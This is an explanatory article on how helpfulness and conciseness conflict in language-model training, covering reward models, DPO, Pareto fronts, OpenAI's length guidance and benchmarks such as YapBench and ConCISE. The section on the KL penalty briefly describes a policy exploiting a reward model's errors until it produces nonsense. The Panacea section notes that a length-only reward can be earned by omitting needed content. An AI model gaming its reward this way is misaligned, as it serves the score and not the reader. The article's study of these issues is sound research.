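# Helpfulness and conciseness in language-model answers: how they conflict and how the trade-off is measured

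## How language models are trained and scored on several qualities at once

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by training a language model further to answer people's requests. Much of this further training relies on human judgement. People read several answers to the same request and mark which is better, and the developer adjusts the model until it produces more answers like the ones they preferred. People judge answers on several qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness, and improving one can worsen the other. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot whose most helpful reply may need explanations too long to be concise.

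### One question, three answers

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how long to boil an egg. The assistant could answer in one line that a soft yolk takes seven minutes and a hard one takes ten. It could write a paragraph that also tells the cook to lower the egg into boiling water and recommends cold water afterwards to stop the cooking. Or it could fill a page, with times for each size of egg, a note on altitude, advice on peeling, and an explanation of why the white sets before the yolk.

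Ana and Ben are labellers, whose job is to judge answers to other people's questions. They are ranking three answers to a simple question: a page, a paragraph and a line. Ana ranks them from longest to shortest, and Ben does the reverse. Both labellers are sensible, and they agree that the page is the most thorough answer and the line is the shortest. They disagree about how much the extra detail is worth to the person who asked.

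Real labellers disagree in the same way. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which people disagreed, drawn from two collections of human comparisons. One pair had a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. In samples of these disagreements, they attributed 38% in one collection and 44% in the other at least partly to what they call verbosity.

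That word needs care, along with three others.

- **Helpfulness** is how far an answer serves what the user is trying to do.
- **Conciseness** is the absence of words the reader does not need.
- **Shortness** is only a low word count.
- **Verbosity** is text beyond what the reader needs. Zhang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the level of detail, explanation or examples that a person likes.

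A ten-page contract can be concise if every clause is necessary, and a two-sentence reply can be verbose if one of the sentences praises the question. Conciseness is therefore harder to measure than length, because deciding which words are unneeded requires a view about who is reading and why.

Developers have often treated conciseness as part of helpfulness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early attempt to describe a good assistant, includes doing a task "as concisely and efficiently as possible" in its description of a helpful AI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Their written guide for labellers lists "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behaviour. Crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant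 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), however, received no definition of "helpful" and mostly interpreted it as they saw fit.

Later guidance treats length as a matter of judgement. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, favours longer responses for informative detail and complete, usable work, but notes that redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, warn against reading requests too literally. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. A "more helpful" label therefore usually reflects some opinion about length, but the label doesn't show how much.

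### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers train models both to imitate answers written by experts and to learn from comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. For some tasks, a program can judge the answers by checking a sum or running code. No such check exists for whether a story is engaging, an example given in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), or for whether an answer about eggs is too long.

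Training usually follows the order used in the InstructGPT project. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer was replaced so that it scores an answer with a single number instead of writing text.

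The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r$ for the reward. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If the paragraph about eggs has a reward of 1.5 and the page has 0.5, the formula gives the paragraph 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. The figure is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when the paragraph's reward is higher by two. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the result because the formula depends only on the difference between them, so a reward of 1.5 can't be interpreted by itself.

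Training infers the rewards from the labellers' choices. The reward model's first estimates are poor, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a labeller picks the page in the example above, which the model gave only a 27% chance of being chosen, the adjustment raises the page's reward and lowers the paragraph's. Over tens of thousands of requests, the model learns to reward any feature that helps predict the choices, whether or not the labellers had it in mind.

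### Training the policy, and keeping it near its starting point

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. Researchers here call the language model a *policy*: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm moves probability towards answers that score well. In its usual form the procedure maximises

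$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model. The left-hand term is the average reward. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved: take the answers it now writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become since the start. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

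Without that penalty, the policy can find answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model is reliable only for text like that in the human comparisons it was trained on, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how a policy that exploits the reward model's errors can end up producing nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps answers varied, where the policy might otherwise settle on one high-scoring reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a simpler reason to use the penalty, which is that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. Length is part of that style, so the penalty also limits changes in length.

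How strongly it restrains them depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability gets multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Here it is for the three egg answers, with invented rewards and starting probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 20% | 12% | 1% |
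| Paragraph | 0.5 | 60% | 57% | 29% |
| Page | 1 | 20% | 31% | 70% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller with these rewards would choose the page over the paragraph only 62% of the time. When the penalty is weak, even this mild preference raises the model's share of page-long answers from 20% to 70%.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be read in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

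$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the last term is the same for each and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model, so the developer can train the policy directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the steps are largest for the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly. The reference model still pulls the policy towards its starting point. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and short dialogues. It learns from the same labels, though, so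 any flaws in them also affect the policy.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One more explicit approach is to judge each quality separately. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines a *preference dimension* as a single, self-consistent and independent aspect for evaluating answers, and its examples include helpfulness and conciseness. Independence is a strong requirement, since many definitions of helpfulness mention length. A *preference vector* is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1 and record how much each dimension matters to a given person.

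Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every score in the first two columns below, each out of ten. Ana weights helpfulness at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2, while Ben weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the totals on the right, which produce opposite rankings.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
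| Paragraph | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Page | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Some comparisons need no weights. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. None of these three answers dominates any other, because the more helpful answers are less concise. A padded paragraph that opens by complimenting the question and closes by repeating the cooking times scores 7 for helpfulness and 4 for conciseness. The plain paragraph dominates it, so no choice of weights can put the padded version ahead.

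An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available option dominates it, meaning that any option that scores better on one dimension scores worse on another. The *Pareto front* is the set of the Pareto-optimal options' scores, here (4, 9), (7, 6) and (9, 2). Cutting padding moves an answer up to the front without making it worse for anyone. Replacing the page with the paragraph moves the answer along the front and makes it worse for Ana. Either change could address a complaint that an assistant talks too much, but both shorten the answer, so a word count can't distinguish them.

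The same terms apply to whole models. Each dimension has a *performance measure*, written $J_i$, that summarises how well the model does over many requests, rather than a score for one answer. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a series of models, each with a different preference vector. Together, these models approximate the Pareto front, and a user can pick one of them.

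### What a single label leaves out

Most training data records which answer a rater preferred without scoring each quality separately, so it doesn't show how the rater weighted them. With the egg scores above, the page beats the line for anyone whose weight on helpfulness exceeds 7/12, or about 0.58. Someone who knows the separate scores can therefore infer from a vote for the page that the voter's weight is between 0.58 and 1. The reward model is trained without those scores, using only Ana's and Ben's opposite choices between the same two answers.

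Zhong and colleagues prove that if labellers agree on the scores for each dimension and differ only in their weights, training on their pooled data amounts to training for one imaginary labeller with the average weights. If Ana and Ben each label half the data, the average weight on helpfulness is 0.6, and the totals become 6.0 for the line, 6.6 for the paragraph and 6.2 for the page. The paragraph wins, although Ana and Ben both rank it second. That is a tolerable compromise, but a single model trained this way cannot give Ana her page and Ben his line. The match with the imaginary labeller is also only approximate in practice, because the proof averages the rewards themselves, whereas a reward model fitted to real votes averages people's choices.

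Standard ways of cleaning the data remove still more disagreement. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to mark each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They kept the three marks that agreed most, so if three labellers side with Ana, Ben's vote disappears. If those three marks still lay far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that either the pair was too subjective or somebody had missed something important. Zhang and colleagues dispute that disagreement is mostly error. By their count, individual taste or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they examined. They also found that Bradley-Terry reward models, even when trained on every individual vote, favoured one answer about as decisively when people had split as when they had agreed.

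Labellers may also have no fixed weights for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness, even unstated ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from those a person forms on the spot from whatever features stand out. The second kind can change with the context. Length is noticeable before a labeller starts reading, so some votes for a longer or shorter answer may not reflect a settled view about how much detail an answer should have.

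## Why a more helpful answer may have to be longer

Even a labeller with consistent preferences would face a trade-off, because adding facts to an answer makes it take longer to read. The philosopher H. P. Grice described both sides of this trade-off in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Two of his maxims for cooperative speakers are to be as informative as the exchange requires and to be no more informative than that.

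Grice was unsure whether the upper limit was needed. Saying too much might only waste time, and a separate maxim about relevance might already cover it. But he saw a possible reason to keep the limit, because surplus information can confuse. It may raise side issues or lead the hearer to assume there was some point in supplying it. For example, a cook who reads a note on altitude may wonder whether her own kitchen is too high up. Extra text can therefore make an answer less helpful.

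*Grice's System*, a course handout that lists Grice's maxims, puts "Be brief" under manner, along with being orderly and avoiding ambiguity. How much a speaker tells is therefore separate from how many words they use, and someone can give exactly the right facts in twice the words they need.

### A price on words

The rational-speech-act model puts numbers on the choice. The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 to predict what people say and how listeners interpret it. In a common form, a speaker who wants to convey a state of affairs $s$ chooses the utterance $u$ with probability

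$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\log L(s \mid u) - C(u)\,]\big).$$

$L(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who takes $u$ literally assigns to $s$, so its logarithm measures how informative the utterance is. $C(u)$ is the utterance's cost. $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one.

Suppose a shelf holds four boxes. Two are red, and one of the red boxes has a dented lid. A speaker who wants that box could ask for "the red one", which gives the listener a one-in-two chance of picking it, or "the red one with the dented lid", which identifies it. The longer phrase is more informative by log 2, or 0.69, but has four more words. With a penalty of 0.1 per word and $\alpha$ = 5, the speaker uses the longer phrase 81% of the time. If the penalty rises to 0.2 per word, the speaker uses it 37% of the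 time.

A long answer takes effort and time from the person speaking as well as the listener, which gives the speaker a reason to stop. Nothing comparable limits a language model's answers unless training adds it. The KL penalty doesn't, because it penalizes departures from the starting model's behavior, which may itself be wordy.

### Four facts and two readers

Informativeness in that formula measures how far an utterance narrows the possibilities, not how much the reader cares. Suppose a question has four relevant facts, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 to whoever asks it. One reader is in a hurry and values the time it takes to read each fact at 3. Another has the afternoon free and values that time at 0.5. The table gives each reader's gain after subtracting the value of the time spent reading.

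| Facts in the answer | Total worth | Hurried reader's gain | Patient reader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 13 |

A fact belongs in the answer if its value to the reader outweighs the effort of reading it. The hurried reader is best served by two facts and the patient reader by all four, so no single answer is best for both. An answer with three facts gives the highest combined gain, 17.5, though neither reader would choose it. Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights produced a similar compromise.

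Putting the most valuable facts first can reduce the conflict, because readers in a hurry can stop early while others read on. This works only if readers can tell that the rest isn't worth their time, which is hard to judge without reading it. Ordering helps even less in speech, which is hard to skim. For voice conversations, OpenAI advises giving a short overview and offering more detail. In its example, a user asks what to consider when planning a thirtieth birthday party, and a spoken list of seven headings counts as a violation because it overloads the user.

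Offering more detail also requires effort from the reader, who has to ask for it. After two facts, the patient reader could still gain 2 from the others, so a follow-up question is worth asking only if that gain outweighs the effort of asking.

Some answers can't be divided into parts that are useful on their own. For example, three-quarters of a computer program may be useless without the rest. Such answers have a minimum length, which is that of the *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for the request.

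### Padding, the frontier and insurance

Whether cutting text makes an answer less helpful depends on what the text contributed. *Padding* is text that no reader needs. OpenAI gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" The good answer is one short sentence. The bad one opens with France's location in Western Europe and praise for its cuisine and architecture, and doesn't name Paris until the third sentence. Cutting the opening makes the answer both more concise and more helpful.

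At the *frontier*, an answer has no padding left, so any further cut removes something useful. OpenAI also considers how many piano tuners work in Chicago. It marks the direct answer, "There are probably about 100", as a violation if it comes without an explanation. The assumptions behind the estimate let the reader check or correct it, but they take up most of the answer, and someone who only wanted a rough figure might not want them.

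Text can also serve as insurance when the assistant doesn't know who is reading. Suppose the note on altitude has a benefit of 10 for a cook in the mountains and none for a cook at sea level, and the effort of reading it subtracts 1 for either. Including the note helps on average if more than one cook in ten lives high enough to need it, even though most readers may get nothing from it. A judge who knows that a particular cook lives by the sea would correctly call the note padding for that cook, but the assistant didn't know where the cook lived.

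An assistant can sometimes ask a clarifying question instead of writing a longer answer that covers every likely meaning of a request. If someone asks for the Giants' roster, a full answer might have to cover a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York and another baseball team in Japan. OpenAI accepts asking which team the user means, or relying on a stored note that the user follows San Francisco, but not guessing without any context. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers an answer about the city in New York, with a sentence offering to cover a different Rochester. That sentence guards against a wrong guess without adding a second list of colleges.

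### If conciseness is already part of helpfulness

Some would deny that helpfulness and conciseness are separate goals. They could argue that a helpful answer respects the reader's time, so an answer that runs too long has failed to be helpful. On this view, the conflict arises only when the assistant doesn't know what the reader needs.

In the four-fact example, if the assistant knows that a reader values the time it takes to read each fact at 3, the best answer for her clearly has two facts. Leaving out the other two loses facts worth 3 in total but saves reading time worth 6. Calling that net gain "helpfulness" is reasonable and close to how many people use the word, but the assistant still has to weigh content against time.

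The argument also holds only if the assistant knows a great deal. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) discusses a request for code that includes no instructions on style. The assistant could explain the code in a chatty way or supply only the code. In principle, the aim of being helpful should determine the right choice, but OpenAI writes that the best behaviour is hard to derive and that working it out for each request is impractical. It therefore sets defaults, which also have the advantage of staying stable over time.

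Asking readers whether they need a fact doesn't always help, because they can't judge the value of a fact they don't know. A cook who has never heard that altitude changes boiling times can't say whether she needs to know it, and asking her would take about as many words as telling her.

Developers who build products on a model also have a stake in the length of its answers. They generally pay by the token, the small unit of text that models process, so they may want shorter answers than their users do. They may also impose a format. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test in which a developer instructs the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The correct response under OpenAI's rules is still one haiku, even though the user clearly wants three.

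So the objection holds for a single known reader who alone is affected by the answer's length and alone decides what makes the answer good. But a deployed model answers many people who type the same words and want different amounts of detail. It can adapt to what the prompt reveals about them, but when the prompt doesn't show how their needs differ, no single length will suit them all.

### OpenAI's guidance on length

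Under the 2024 draft's section on being thorough but efficient, the assistant should prefer informative detail and complete work, as described earlier, and take on laborious tasks without complaint. Two considerations favour shorter answers. A response that reaches the hard limit on tokens per message breaks off unfinished, and uninformative or redundant text is wasteful, as also mentioned earlier.

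The warning about redundancy deals with padding, and the token limit is technical. The list therefore gives the assistant no reason to leave out a useful, non-redundant fact for the reader's sake, even when reading it takes more effort than the fact is worth.

The October 2025 version keeps the same considerations and adds warnings against excessive hedging, disclaimers and repeated apologies. A passage on "conversational sense" calls for longer answers on complicated topics, step-by-step advice and sensitive subjects, and shorter ones for small talk, simple factual questions and bouncing ideas around. This comes closer to estimating, from the kind of request, how much a reader will be willing to read.

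OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of those revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover topics such as guidance for teenagers and the handling of false premises. They mention no change to the advice on length, so the considerations from 2024 probably still apply.

The August revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate hidden reasoning, some of which may have affected length. Under the October 2025 text, a model that couldn't work through a hard problem privately was supposed to put avoiding errors ahead of answering directly, and its ideal output might look like an inner monologue. Those words helped the model reach the answer, whether or not the reader wanted them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company once had to advise models to show their work before answering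 problems that require calculation, and that newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. A model that does this work in hidden reasoning can give a correct answer without including the work in it.

### How other conflicts compare

OpenAI lets users and developers change the default depth and format of an answer, but it doesn't let them override hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb. A longer answer mostly takes up the time of the user who asked for it. Bomb instructions put other people at risk, and the user can't consent for them. An extra sentence about eggs also makes an answer only slightly worse for a hurried cook, while a single sentence can make a safe answer dangerous.

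Grice's maxims can conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence. OpenAI addresses the same choice with a question about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. It accepts "over 100" but treats "127" as a violation because the assistant isn't certain of that figure. The precise figure would be more informative without being longer, so this conflict isn't about length. In other cases, honesty does make an answer longer. When a user asks for a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables per line and the assistant is unsure of its counting, OpenAI wants it to add a note advising the user to check.

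Creativity and factual accuracy conflict only for some requests. OpenAI encourages creative risks as long as they don't compromise truthfulness. A witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property, such as "The House Always Wins", makes no factual claim, but an invented anecdote in a company history would make the history less accurate. In these examples, whether the two qualities are compatible depends on what the user asked for, an idea that is the central claim of a paper from May 2026.

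### Whether the prompt sets the limit

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that a prompt limits the combinations of rewards its answers can reach. They took prompts from a safety collection and a helpfulness collection, and had a model write 16, 32 or 64 answers to each. A model judge scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier marked them safe or unsafe. On the safety prompts, over 30% of answers got the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers didn't raise the limit.

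Part of that result follows from the scale. The judge was instructed to reward detail and ignore whether the content was dangerous, so a refusal to explain how to make a bomb has to score badly. For a purely harmful request, helpfulness in this sense and harmlessness are close to opposites. That opposition is consistent with the claim about prompts but makes it less surprising.

MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation) changes the prompts used in training. A language model merges a harmful request with an unrelated ordinary one, such as how to make a bomb and how to balance the equation for burning methane. A good answer to the merged prompt can explain the equation in full and decline the bomb request. The researchers generated four versions of each merged prompt and sampled eight answers to each version. They kept the version with the widest reward gap between its best safe answer and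 its worst unsafe one, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the safe answer.

The table shows results for one starting model, Llama-3-SFT. The harmless rate is measured on a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness win rate on a set of general ones. A win rate of 50% means parity with the starting model.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
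| Harmlessness only, DPO | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only, DPO | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Both together, DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Both together, MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness, MORA | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness, MORA | 99.8% | 64.4% |

When the model learned helpfulness and harmlessness together, MORA beat ordinary DPO on both, and also beat training for helpfulness alone. The test requests were standard rather than merged, so the limits on what a model could achieve on them hadn't changed. The earlier models must therefore have been inside the Pareto front, as a padded answer is, with room to improve on both qualities. But the title's claim to break the ceiling is too strong, because the win rate dropped to 64.4% when harmlessness was trained last, so some trade-off remained.

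Huang and colleagues tested helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but not conciseness. One of their examples suggests that this omission matters. When asked why turkey became the official food of Thanksgiving, the original model replied in two sentences. The MORA model's reply, which they present as an improvement, is more than three times as long. It gives the date of the holiday and makes the same point about official foods at the beginning and the end.

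Their idea carries over to length fairly naturally. "What is the capital of France?" has an answer that is both fully helpful and very short. "Explain the causes of World War One in detail" has no such answer, and OpenAI marks a four-sentence reply to it as a violation. "How long should I boil an egg?" is harder because the best length depends on details the question leaves out. The counterpart of merging prompts would be to add those details, for example that the cook is standing at the stove or is writing a cookbook. Sampling 64 answers to the question without them would produce many different lengths, but no evidence about which one the cook wants.

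## How helpfulness and conciseness are each given a number

To find out whether an assistant is on the Pareto front, researchers need separate scores for how helpful and how concise its answers are. Neither score is easy to get. A word count measures only shortness, and helpfulness scores usually rise with length because useful content takes words.

### Three versions of the performance measure

In *Panacea*, Zhong and colleagues define the performance measure $J_i$ in three ways, one for each way of training a model. The simplest goes with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers:

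$$J_{\text{SFT},i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_i}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

$\mathcal{D}_i$ is a collection of questions $x$ and example answers $y$ for dimension $i$, such as concise answers. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes exactly that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the collection. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so zero is the best possible value. Zhong and colleagues report the *loss*, the same quantity with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better.

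The version for reinforcement learning is the objective from the first section, with a separate reward $r_i$ for each dimension:

$$J_{\text{RLHF},i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_i(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big].$$

Here the policy writes the answer $y$ itself, and $r_i$ scores it. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Zhong and colleagues report only the average reward, without this penalty.

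For DPO, the data consist of pairs. On dimension $i$, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Write $g(y)$ for the number of times more probable an answer has become since training began, which is $\pi(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The measure averages over the pairs:

$$J_{\text{DPO},i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g(y_w) - \beta \log g(y_l)\big)\big].$$

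The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two terms into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as probable and the rejected answer half as probable. The difference is then 0.1 × log 40, or 0.37, which $\sigma$ turns into 59%. The logarithm of that probability is −0.53, up from −0.69 at the start of training, when the probability was 50%.

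The reported number for DPO is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer's probability has grown by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. The pair above counts as a full success, even though 59% is not far from 50%.

High accuracy on conciseness doesn't guarantee short answers. Suppose a model gives a particular page-long answer 20% of the time and a particular one-line answer 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 10% and 2%. The pair counts as correct because the short answer's probability doubled while the long answer's halved, but the model is still five times as likely to give the long answer.

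The supervised loss has a similar weakness, because both it and DPO accuracy depend on the probabilities of answers already in the data. Of the three reported numbers, only the average reward is based on answers that the policy writes.

### Conciseness as a length limit

Zhong and colleagues added conciseness to a dataset that had human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness but none for conciseness. They therefore calculated it from length. For reinforcement learning, the reward is

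$$r_{\text{concise}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\max} & \text{if } l_y \le c,\\[2pt] r_{\max} + 1 - \dfrac{l_y}{c} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $l_y$ is the answer's length in tokens, $c$ is a threshold and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. They set $r_{\max}$ to 4 and $c$ to 50.

| Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | −1 |

Past the 50-token threshold, every additional 50 tokens lower the reward by one point. This penalty is like the cost term in the rational-speech-act model, except that it doesn't apply to the first 50 tokens, so a language model gains no reward by cutting a 40-token answer to ten.

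The formula depends only on length. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the incorrect reply "Lyon" scores the full 4 points, as does a blank reply. A 50-token answer of only compliments also scores 4, while a 300-token contract in which every clause is necessary scores −1.

For DPO, Zhong and colleagues marked the shorter answer in each pair as preferred. A pair with 299 and 300 tokens therefore gets the same kind of label as a pair with 3 and 300. The labels also have no length allowance, so they favour a 10-token answer over a 40-token one, although the reward treats the two as equal.

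For the supervised version, Zhong and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing model, to answer a set of instructions "in a concise way" and used its replies as training examples. Choosing which words to leave out takes some judgement, so these examples may capture conciseness better than a word count does. But the loss only measures how closely the policy imitates Llama 3. A policy that shifted probability from Llama's answer to a more concise one would have a higher loss.

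A length-based reward is easier to defend as one part of a training objective. If the developer also rewards helpfulness, the answer "Lyon" should lose points for helpfulness, whatever it gains for conciseness. The conciseness reward then only has to discourage length. But a high score on that reward does not show that answers are concise, because a model can earn it by leaving out things the reader needed.

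### Characters beyond a sufficient answer

A better measure of conciseness would take into account how long the answer needed to be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduce a benchmark called YapBench, which pairs each prompt with a minimal sufficient answer as its baseline. For model $M$ and prompt $i$, the excess length is

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\},$$

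where $L_i(M)$ is the length of the model's answer and $B_i$ is the length of the baseline, both in characters. For "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A reply of 113 characters therefore scores 100, and lower is better. A reply shorter than the baseline scores zero.

YapBench has 304 English prompts in three categories. Sixty have little or no content, such as "help" or "42", and call for a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify. Another 126 are factual questions with very short answers, and 118 ask for a single line of code. Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's YapIndex by averaging its median excess length in each of the three categories. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result, but the result then doesn't show how long those answers are.

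They tested 76 models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally adds to a product. Some of the results were:

| Model | Little content | Factual | Code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
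| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the best index of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the worst. Models often did well in one category and poorly in another. GPT-5 had the lowest excess on factual questions but wrote hundreds of unneeded characters in reply to prompts with little content. GPT-4o was fairly brief except when someone asked for code. A developer who wanted to make either model more concise would learn more from the median for each category than from the index.

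Borisov and colleagues also compared the index with release dates for the 57 models whose dates they had. They found a correlation of 0.21, which they read as a mild tendency for newer models to be wordier. This is weak evidence, because release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and if there were no trend, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 12% of the time. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

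The researchers set the baselines by judgement, cutting each one to the shortest form that still seemed correct and clear. They also rewrote or removed prompts that caused repeated disagreement, and would probably have done so with the egg question. YapBench therefore measures padding on questions where almost everyone wants a short answer, and a good score doesn't show that a model can judge the right length for a harder question.

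Some of the excess may also be useful to some readers. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation. YapBench's rules for factual questions allow only a word or short phrase, so the explanation counts as excess. But a reader who expected the Sahara might think the bare answer was a mistake. The insurance problem from the previous section therefore arises even on a question chosen to avoid it.

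YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. Borisov and colleagues argue that the factual and coding prompts are easy enough for almost any current assistant to get right. That is reasonable for the main answer but not for the text around it. In one of their examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet and gives its diameter as 4,879 kilometres, then adds that Pluto is larger, with a diameter of 2,377 kilometres. That false sentence has the same effect on the score as a true one of the same length.

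### Compressing an answer to see what can go

Writing a baseline for every question is slow, and often none is available. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only the question and the answer. It defines an answer as concise if removing any words would harm its meaning or accuracy, and it uses a language model to estimate how much could be cut.

The model first writes three shorter versions of the answer. One is a summary in new words, another consists of the most relevant sentences from the original, and the third is the original with every non-essential word removed. A second prompt then asks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score averages the three lengths as shares of the original:

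$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right).$$

$|A|$ is the number of words in the answer, and $|AS|$, $|ES|$ and $|RW|$ are the numbers of words in the three shorter versions. If the shorter versions of a 100-word answer have 50, 60 and 70 words, the answer's score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the model removed few words.

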